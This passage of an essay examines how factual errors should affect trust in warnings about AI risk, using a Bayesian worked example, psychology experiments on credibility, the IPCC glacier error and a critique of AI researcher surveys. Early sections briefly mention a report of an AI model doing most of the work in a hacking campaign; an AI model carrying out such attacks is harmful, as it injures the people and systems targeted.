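| AI 2027 | The equations, the code and the assumptions | The judgement behind the assumptions |
| Espionage report, 2025 | Very little | Who the attackers were and how much the AI did |
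| HAWK attack, July 2026 | The attack itself, on fresh keys | How independently the model had worked |
| Lattice papers, November 2026 | The proofs and the cost of the attack | How independently the model had worked |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, December 2026 | Nothing | Everything |

Checkable claims don't always earn more trust, because a check can find errors. "AI 2027" received one of the most detailed attacks because it included enough information for a physicist to find the faults. Publication did improve the argument that followed. titotal could point to particular equations, the authors could change them, and readers could judge both the criticisms and the changes. The critics of the espionage report had no equation or log entry to dispute, so they could only question Anthropic's motives and complain about what was missing.

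Anthropic was responsible for both the espionage report and the HAWK attack, so its general reputation alone cannot explain the contrast between them. But the two cases differ in several other ways. Cryptographers expect people to attack their schemes, and NIST's competition exists to find weak candidates before anyone depends on them. The HAWK team had a private warning and time to respond. Hacking victims often prefer to stay anonymous, and intelligence about a foreign state is rarely public.

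The warnings also differed in what their audiences stood to lose by accepting them. For a small group of designers, accepting the HAWK result meant losing a promising scheme. Accepting the claims about biological weapons might have meant restricting open models that many engineers use and value, and the same conflict came up again in the fight over California's AI bill, SB 1047. People tend to look harder for faults in an argument when they dislike its conclusion. With so few cases, nobody can separate this effect from the effect of a missing control group, which was a serious fault whatever the critics' motives.

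Some warnings also concern information that would be dangerous to publish. A company that releases a full test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or a working attack on encryption that banks rely on, may cause the harm it is warning about. Anthropic partly avoided this problem with the lattice papers by sending drafts to independent cryptographers for assessment two weeks before publication. Soghoian wants the government to do something similar for the undisclosed weaknesses by briefing academic cryptographers and letting them speak publicly. As he understands it, those who already know the details are sworn to secrecy.

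## How finding an error changes trust in its source

An engineer who reads a company's claim that an AI model did 80–90% of the work in a hacking campaign cannot inspect the company's logs, but can often check something else the company has published. If that other claim is wrong, the engineer may reasonably trust the percentage less, because the same people made both claims and presumably took similar care over them. How much less trust is reasonable depends mainly on how much more often careless sources make mistakes than careful ones.

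### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a software engineer is reading an essay on AI risk by an unfamiliar author. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The engineer starts out 70% sure that the author is careful, then checks five randomly chosen claims about software. Careful authors get 5% of such claims wrong, and careless authors get 30% wrong. If the engineer finds k errors, the rule is:

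P(careful | k) = 0.7 × P(k | careful) ÷ [0.7 × P(k | careful) + 0.3 × P(k | careless)]

The bar means "given", so P(k | careful) is the chance that a careful author would make exactly k errors in five claims. For one error this is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.204, because any of the five claims could be the wrong one and the other four must be right. For a careless author it is 5 × 0.30 × 0.70⁴, or about 0.360. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.143 and 0.108, so the probability that the author is careful, given one error, is 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.108), or about 57%.

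| Errors in five claims | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | First chance × 0.7 | Second chance × 0.3 | Probability the author is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.774 | 0.168 | 0.542 | 0.050 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.360 | 0.143 | 0.108 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.309 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 14% |

Errors count for much more than correct claims in this example. Each error divides the odds that the author is careful by six (0.30 ÷ 0.05), while each correct claim multiplies them by only about 1.36 (0.95 ÷ 0.70). An author therefore needs about six correct claims to make up for one error. Readers can still trust someone with a long record of accuracy after an error that would badly damage a stranger's credibility.

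The engineer can now estimate how reliable the author is on subjects the engineer cannot check, such as biology or Chinese politics. Before any checking, the expected error rate was 12.5%. It falls to 7% if all five claims are correct, and rises to 16% if one is wrong and 27% if two are. Even with two errors, nearly three-quarters of the author's other claims are probably right, so rejecting all of them would be an overreaction. But arguments about AI risk often have several steps. If a conclusion depends on four claims the engineer cannot check, the chance that all four are true is 77% if the engineer found no errors and 32% if the engineer found two.

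### When the calculation misleads

The calculation treats every error as a separate piece of evidence. If two of the five claims came from the same faulty blog post, they were bound to fail together, so the engineer has in effect made four checks and found one failure. The chance that the author is careful is then 49% rather than 14%. Correct claims can also share a cause. Five facts copied from one good textbook amount to a single check, which raises the chance from 70% to 76%, whereas five independent checks would raise it to 91%.

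A hostile reader might check only the five claims that look weakest. Even careful authors make more errors in such claims, so the rates of 5% and 30% no longer apply. If the rates for these claims are 20% for careful authors and 50% for careless ones, finding one error in the five should raise the engineer's estimate that the author is careful to 86%, because a careless author would probably have made more. Finding two should lower it to 60%. A reader who treats these claims as a random sample will judge the author far too harshly.

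Selective reporting has a similar effect. A careful author who makes fifty claims in an essay has a 72% chance of getting at least two wrong. If a critic checks all fifty and publicises two errors, people who learn only that the essay contains at least two errors should lower their estimate that the author is careful from 70% to about 63%. To conclude much more, they would need to know how many claims the critic checked.

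The example also assumes that care is a general trait, so that an error about software is evidence that the author is less reliable on biology. Research on witnesses gives some reason to doubt this. According to *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, even minor inconsistencies can make people believe a witness less, but researchers now think an inconsistency reveals "little or nothing" about the accuracy of the witness's other statements. Memory may be a special case, since witnesses cannot look up what they saw, while an author who repeats a claim without opening the original study could easily do the same in another field. However, an author who is careless about software may still be an expert on biology.

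Sources may also change what they say to protect their reputations. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) presents a mathematical model of an expert who wants to seem accurate and whose audience compares the expert's report with what later happens. In the model, the expert typically does not want to report truthfully and can credibly communicate only part of what they know. Punishing errors therefore does not guarantee honest warnings, since an advocate with private evidence of an unlikely danger might play it down to stay closer to what listeners expect.

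### Confident sources who turn out to be wrong

Experiments show that people judge a source's credibility partly by its errors on side issues, especially when the source was confident. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with college students. In one, as described in The Psychologist, the students compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. They found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, a mistake unrelated to the accident.

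The students seem to have been judging calibration, or how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy. In two later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which of two opposing witnesses people believed. Credibility depended on whether the witnesses "were justified in believing what they believed". This suggests that an advocate who repeats an error from a normally reliable source should lose less credibility than one who guessed. The skill takes time to develop, since *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults distrusted badly calibrated informants but five- and six-year-olds did not.

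Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied advisers instead of witnesses and offered prizes for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant received advice from one of four fictional advisers, who was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. The participants later rated the advisers' credibility on a five-point scale.

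| Adviser's average confidence | Rating if right five times | Rating if wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped accurate advisers and hurt inaccurate ones, but accuracy mattered far more. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, works out to about 0.44 for accuracy and 0.09 for the way confidence changed accuracy's effect.

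For the last five photographs, the advisers stopped stating their confidence and the participants no longer found out the correct weights. The advice on these photographs was always right, but people whose adviser had been wrong earlier moved only 54% of the way from their own guess to the adviser's, compared with 84% for people whose adviser had been right. The first group could not check the advice, so they had no way of knowing that discounting it made their answers worse. Their advisers had been wrong five times in a row, which is a much worse record than one error in an essay.

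Sah and colleagues' second study, with 377 participants, helps explain why overconfidence persists. Confidence made people less likely to look for the errors that would have damaged an adviser's credibility. Participants who received no information about accuracy moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% towards an unconfident adviser's. Another group could give up a ticket in a prize lottery to find out how accurate their adviser was. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% did so, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

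One or two mistakes may not matter much to lay people. In *Would you believe an intoxicated witness?*, about 270 participants rated a witness's credibility. The average rating was 2.07 when the witness's statement contained no errors, 2.02 when it contained a few and 1.64 when it contained many. The difference between no errors and a few was small enough to be due to chance, while the overall effect of errors was moderate (partial eta squared 0.095). In the worked example, a single error mattered a good deal, but that result depended on assuming that careful authors rarely make any.

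None of these experiments tested engineers reading about AI. The participants were mostly students or other lay people, and they learned about errors from the experimenters. An engineer who spots a mistake unaided may take it more seriously, or may excuse it, knowing from experience that good engineers often make similar mistakes.

### Stating uncertainty

Since overconfidence is risky, a speaker might do better to say how uncertain a claim is. Many experts worry that this will make them look incompetent, and earlier studies gave them some reason to. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that across several studies, 25–49% of participants took numerical ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

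van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true number could be "somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the combined results of all four experiments as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

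| How the text expressed uncertainty | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range made people trust the number slightly less, which is sensible if they had not realised it was uncertain, but it had almost no effect on their trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced trust in both by more. Van der Bles and colleagues then showed 1,531 readers of the BBC News website different versions of a real article on unemployment, and a range did not reduce trust in either the figure or the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a larger experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*.

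These results suggest that an advocate loses little trust by giving a range such as "between 10% and 30%", and that saying "the figure is uncertain" may be worse. But the experiments were about official statistics on the present or recent past. An unemployment figure comes from a survey with a known margin of error, while a range for the arrival of superhuman AI rests largely on judgement. An engineer might reasonably ask where such a range came from before trusting it.

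### Admitting a mistake

People who find an error in their own work may keep quiet for fear of making things worse. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* says researchers who have lost confidence in their own findings may worry that a correction will undermine the credibility of their whole research record.

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding, either their own or someone else's. In the scenario, the original researcher then posted a comment online, either accepting that the finding looked wrong or insisting that it was real. The participants rated the damage to that researcher's reputation from 1 to 5.

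Among the 145 who judged somebody else, the average damage was 2.09 when the researcher admitted being wrong and 2.38 when they did not, a modest difference (partial eta squared 0.06). Suspicion of the researcher's other work, which is closest to the discount in the worked example, was 2.05 after an admission and 2.27 otherwise, but chance could explain that gap (p = 0.062). The scientists were too pessimistic about themselves, since those who imagined their own finding failing expected damage of 2.87, while those judging another person gave 2.24.

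This is better evidence about technical readers than most of the other experiments provide, though Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited mainly through psychology channels and asked about an imaginary case. They had no comparison group in which the finding held up, so the study shows that admitting an error is better than denying it, but not that admitting it restores all the lost trust.

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) found in two studies with 702 people that members of the public also trusted researchers more when the researchers criticised their own work. In the second study, most of the difference came from the researchers who offered no self-criticism, so they may have lost more trust than the self-critical ones gained.

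Bayes' rule can explain why an admission helps. Suppose careful authors admit 80% of the errors that readers point out and careless ones admit 40%. In the worked example, one error left a 57% chance that the author was careful. An admission would raise this to 73%, and a refusal would lower it to 31%. But if careful and careless authors admitted errors equally often, perhaps because every employer required it, readers could not use an admission to judge how careful the author was.

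### The Himalayan glaciers

A well-documented case of a serious error in an important warning comes from climate science. In a 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, perhaps sooner, was "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence gave their area as 500,000 square kilometres, shrinking to 100,000 by the same year, although they actually covered about 33,000.

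*Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) traces the figures to a paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who predicted that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In 1999 an Indian magazine, *Down to Earth*, applied his figures to the Himalaya and changed the year to 2035. The IPCC's paragraph closely follows the magazine's wording, though it cites a report by the conservation group WWF. A table in the same section also repeats the magazine's arithmetic error. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, but the magazine divided by 21 and got 135 metres a year instead of 23.

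Reviewers had questioned the paragraph before publication, and the glaciologist Georg Kaser says he warned the IPCC about it in 2006. The writing team replied to eight comments on the section by saying it had made revisions, but in five of those cases it had left the text unchanged.

The IPCC's mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 attracted little notice until November 2009, when the Canadian geographer Graham Cogley looked up the original sources (MIT Technology Review, *Climate change authority admits mistake*, 2010). On January 20, 2010, the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and said it regretted failing to apply its own standards. It stood by its broader conclusion that the loss of mountain glaciers would speed up during the century and reduce water supplies. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, noted that the 2035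 date did not appear in the summary for policymakers or the overall synthesis report. Part of the faulty paragraph did appear in a technical summary. The Independent reported that Harold Shapiro, who chaired an outside review of the IPCC, said the error "did dent the credibility of the process" and called the response "slow and inadequate".

Associated Press' *UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers* (2010) counted five errors in one paragraph of the IPCC's report. If a reader treated these as five independent failures, the rates in the worked example would put the chance that the IPCC was careful at 0.03%. But several of the mistakes had come from the same magazine article. Counting all five as one failed check gives 28%, before the reader checks any of the volume's other 937 pages. The ignored warnings are further evidence against the team that wrote the section, but weaker evidence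 against the separate IPCC group that covered the physical science, which had documented the world's melting glaciers in detail.

Some accounts of the error also contain errors. Banerjee and Collins found no article that covered all the main issues without a substantial mistake. A web page by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, *Trust in Scientists*, says that the IPCC wrote 2035 instead of 2050.

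### What happened to trust in climate science

The effect of the glacier error is hard to isolate because another controversy, which the press called "Climategate", broke at almost the same time. In November 2009 somebody released hacked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics said the emails showed a conspiracy to manipulate data. Several investigations found no support for this accusation.

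A BBC poll in February 2010 found that belief in global warming had fallen by a net nine percentage points in Britain since November. Black (2010), in *Rising scepticism*, doubted that news of flaws in climate science was responsible and thought an unusually cold winter was a likelier cause. Of the people who had heard about the flaws, 16% said they were now more convinced of the risks, 11% said they were less convinced, and 73% said the stories had not changed their views (BBC, 2010). However, people are not always good at explaining their own changes of mind.

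Most Americans barely noticed the glacier error. Stanford's group found in June 2010 that one in four Americans remembered hearing about mistakes in the IPCC report, and 81% of those could not recall any details. Only 13% said IPCC reports should not be trusted. The share with at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that internet searches for "global warming hoax" were higher in the year before the two controversies than in the year after.

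Trust probably fell temporarily between 2006 and 2020, which surveys from those two years could miss. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2012) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found a significant decline in trust in scientists, which it attributed partly to the emails. The decline was concentrated in particular groups.

Television weather forecasters are closer to an engineering audience, since many have scientific training. *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) surveyed 571 of them a few weeks after the emails came out. Of those who had followed the story, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, 2% said more certain that it was, and 56% reported no effect.

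The forecasters' previous opinions made a large difference to how they reacted to the story. About 74% of those who already rejected global warming said the story had made them more certain, while 25% of those who accepted it said the story had moved them towards doubt. Political conservatives also reacted more strongly than liberals. Professional certification in meteorology had no significant effect. Maibach and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence.

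The forecasters were reacting to accusations of misconduct, not to a confirmed factual error, and they were surveyed while the story was still in the news. But their answers suggest that technical training does not prevent people from using a scandal to confirm what they already believe. Engineers who dislike AI regulation may use an advocate's mistake in the same way, while those who already fear AI may be too quick to forgive it.

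### Which errors should matter

A factual error can weaken an argument by removing a fact that the conclusion needs or by giving readers a reason to doubt the author's other claims. The IPCC's mistaken glacier date mattered directly to anyone planning India's water supply for the 2030s. To someone asking whether people were warming the planet, it mattered only as evidence of how carefully the IPCC had worked.

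The same simplification can be harmless in one argument and misleading in another. Saying that AlphaZero trained for four hours without mentioning its 5,000 chips hardly matters if the point is that a machine can surpass people without studying their games, but it matters a great deal if the point is that a small group could cheaply do the same. An engineer can test a simplification by restoring the missing detail and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

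Harmless simplifications should also do little damage to trust, because careful authors use them too. If careful authors round off or omit a minor detail in 40% of their claims and careless authors do so in 50%, one such simplification should lower the engineer's confidence that an author is careful only slightly, from 70% to 65%. A real error in the worked example, on its own, would lower it to 28%. Readers who count every simplification as an error will therefore distrust many careful authors, particularly those who write for the public.

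The direction of the errors also matters. Careless mistakes should exaggerate some dangers and understate others. If five unrelated mistakes all make AI sound more dangerous, the author may be choosing facts to suit the conclusion, which gives an engineer particular reason to doubt the alarming claims that remain unchecked. If the mistakes go in both directions, the author is probably just careless, and some dangers may be worse than the essay says.

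## How many AI researchers and engineers doubt the risk

Engineers who find a mistake in a warning about AI usually already have an opinion about the danger. The best evidence on such opinions comes from surveys of people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which about 2,700 researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" for humanity in the long run. About 42% put the chance below 5%, 20% put it at at least 5% but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

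Some people who doubt the risk think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, some think AI that matches people at everything is a long way off, and some think safety research is a poor use of effort. A researcher can hold one of these opinions without the others, so a single count of "sceptics" would be misleading.

### Surveys of published researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Another team ran a similar survey in 2019. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covers its results on policy and safety, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) covers its forecasts. Both teams emailed researchers who had recently published papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 survey added researchers who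 had published in four other conferences and journals.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who answered | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Even odds of human-level AI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 69% | 70% |

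The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. AI Impacts defines human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 survey used a lower threshold, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and a broader definition of safety research, so its column is not strictly comparable with the others.

### Doubt about extinction

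In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 0%. About one in ten respondents in 2023 put it at 25% or higher.

Optimism about AI is much more common than certainty that it is safe. In a 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Two surveys published in 2025 also found optimism among experts, but they don't show how many dismiss the possibility of extinction. University College London surveyed roughly 4,250 AI researchers, and just over half thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. From August to October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States who had written or presented work for AI conferences. Of these, 56% expected AI to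 have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public.

AI Impacts also asked about extinction more directly. It randomly assigned each respondent one of several versions of the question to see how much the wording mattered.

| Outcome | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
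| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The last row has the highest figures, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. In 2022 AI Impacts thought this might be chance, or might reflect people's tendency to find a specific story more convincing than a general one. Chance became a poor explanation in 2023, when much larger groups' answers showed the same pattern. The 3.2-point gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard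 error.

A question's wording can affect estimates far more than this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey of the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

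Those respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a researcher who thought the probability was minuscule would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. Given her argument, researchers probably didn't make an error of that size, but their "5%" may not be a careful estimate.

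### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023 several safety advocates told the public that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, made the claim twice and compared the researchers to astronomers tracking an asteroid. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, asked readers of *The New York Times* whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of a crash.

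The figure comes from the 2022 question about human inability to control AI. Of the 738 people who took part in the survey, 162 answered that question, and exactly half of them (81) gave a probability of 10% or more. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, giving a range of 42% to 58%, before allowing for the people who did not take part.

The retellings changed the result in different ways. Tegmark left out both the loss of control and the alternative outcome, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so his readers would have thought the question was about extinction alone. Harari and his co-authors kept the disempowerment but wrote of a danger "from future A.I. systems", which is close to the wording of the question whose median answer was 5%. They also implied that more than 700 people had answered, and called them "top academics and researchers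 behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". The respondents had published conference papers, and many had no connection with those companies.

Leaving out disempowerment matters because nobody knows how much of the probability it accounts for. Grace acknowledges that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. If people survived but permanently lost control of their affairs, that would still be an existential catastrophe, but most listeners would not call it extinction.

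One of the best-known rebuttals contains a serious error of its own. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, correctly pointed out that only 162 people had answered and that advocates had chosen the version of the question with the higher median. But he divided 162 by the 4,271 researchers AI Impacts had contacted and reported a response rate of 4%. This was wrong because AI Impacts had shown the question to only a random subset of participants, whose opinions should be much the same as the whole group's. The true response rate was 17%, which is still low enough to be a fair objection.

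The 2023 survey supports a weaker version of the claim about "half of AI researchers." Depending on the wording of the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, and only the question about loss of control reached half. An advocate could accurately say, "In a 2023 survey, roughly two in five AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad." This is nearly as alarming as the popular version and much easier to defend. The popular version slightly exaggerated the share of researchers, and it exaggerated how much anyone knew about their views by more.

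The asteroid analogy is also flawed, because an astronomer's estimate would come from measurements of the asteroid's orbit and would not double when someone rephrased the question. Sundin preferred to compare AI researchers to the Wright brothers judging the dangers of a jumbo jet in 1903, since nobody in 2023 knew how to build the kind of AI in question. His comparison favors his own argument, just as the plane analogy favors Harari's. It shows how little the respondents had to go on, but it gives no reason to think the danger is smaller than they estimated.

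Journalists simplified the 2023 results too. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was a 5% chance of an existential threat, but 58% put the chance at 5% or more, and many of them put it much higher. Semafor also wrote that nearly 58% agreed AI could trigger catastrophic consequences, but a researcher who answered 1% would presumably have agreed too.

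### People who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. Among those who did, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Across everyone contacted, the share would be 6% if none of the nonparticipants would have given that answer and 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true figure depends on why people did not take part.

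A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) commented that many researchers do not worry about AI and so may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offering participants $50. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, which suggests that few quit in annoyance when extinction came up.

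Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to promote a cause. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. This makes it hard to believe that safety advocates produced the 5% median by answering in large numbers. However, a researcher who thinks all speculation about AI's future is pointless might ignore even a neutral invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections from critics who doubted the value of such questions.

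By this standard, the University College London survey is weaker evidence, despite its size. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4% and notes that the organisers seem to have excluded about a fifth of the completed answers. AI Impacts is comparing a rival's survey with its own, but either side can easily check a response rate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. Before the event, held at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was in the 40–60% range, while the researchers' median had been 5%. People who attend an event on existential risk are not typical, and neither are the experts journalists quote most. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within ten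 years at over 10%. The median researcher in 2023 gave 5% for a broader range of outcomes over the next hundred years.

### Doubt that human-level AI is near

Opinions about timing are even more sensitive to wording. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the results, that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

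The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. People asked to name the year when human-level AI would become as likely as not put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates put it 34 years away. An advocate and a critic could each quote this survey accurately and leave their audiences with opposite impressions.

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method and gave no date, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to succeed within a few years. Critics of safety advocates nevertheless often take the result to mean that AGI is far away.

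The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel to follow such opinions over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. The institute recruits the panel's members, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers. *Introducing LEAP*, an early summary, reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer.

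The panel had instead estimated what percentage of its own members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each scenario. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may think it has almost no chance of being the most popular choice. The institute that ran the survey had misdescribed its own result, and it corrected the wording of its report after a reader pointed out the mistake in November 2025.

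### Doubt that safety research matters

In a 2022 AI Impacts survey of published researchers, 11% wanted society to give safety research less priority, 20% wanted no change, and 69% wanted more. But the survey's definition of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how to spread the benefits of AI, as well as work on long-term existential risks. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction could still want more safety research.

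AI Impacts also asked respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system will do exactly what its instructions specify, including harmful things its designers forgot to rule out. In 2022 only 18% thought this was not a real problem or not an important one, and 58% called it very important or among the most important in the field. Yet 40% thought that working on it today was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, while 27% thought it more valuable. Many of these researchers evidently accepted that the problem existed but doubted that it was urgent.

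People who support safety research don't necessarily want to slow AI down. When asked in 2023 what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. An advocate who cites the 70% who wanted more safety research as support for a pause is claiming more than the survey shows.

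Few respondents to these surveys specialize in AI safety. In the 2019 survey, only 15% said they were very familiar with the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 experts, many of whom had little exposure to core safety concepts.

### "No scientific support"

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), most AI experts in academia and industry say there is "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species". The article cites no survey for this statement, which is as sweeping as the claim about "half of AI researchers" and deserves the same scrutiny.

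The closest evidence in its favour is a 2023 survey question about whether people's concerns over future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 671 researchers who answered, a small majority thought they largely did, with 11% answering "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". But the question covered all future risks, from job losses to extinction, and did not specify whose concerns were meant. Most respondents in 2023 also expected human-level AI to be decades away, which suggests they would have rejected a warning of extinction within a year or two.

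However, "imminent" could mean next year or within twenty years, and the AI Impacts surveys did not ask whether such warnings had scientific support. Researchers can think an outcome is unlikely and still think there is evidence for it. "No scientific support" is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, unless most of them thought their own estimates had no scientific basis, as some may have.

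The newspaper could have written that most AI researchers in a 2023 survey considered human extinction unlikely, though more than half gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome that bad. That would have shown readers that the experts were divided, but the published sentence suggests they were close to agreement.

### Engineers who do not publish research

Most engineers never publish a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, so we can learn little about their views from these surveys. The samples include software and security engineers only if they also publish AI research. Zhang and colleagues warned that their method might under-represent industry researchers who work on products, and found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

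Surveys of working programmers tend to ask about the tools they use. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, which anyone could join, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. This is useful evidence about daily experience, but it could support opposite views of the larger danger from AI. A programmer who corrects an AI model's mistakes every day may conclude either that the technology is too weak to threaten anyone or that nobody should put it in charge of anything important.

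The 1,200 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were a substantial group, but a petition does not show how many colleagues read it and disagreed. The 5% median and the 70% support for more safety research may not apply to software engineers in general.

### Answers that events have overtaken

Progress in 2026 has made the capability forecasts look much too cautious. In a 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to have even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years later.

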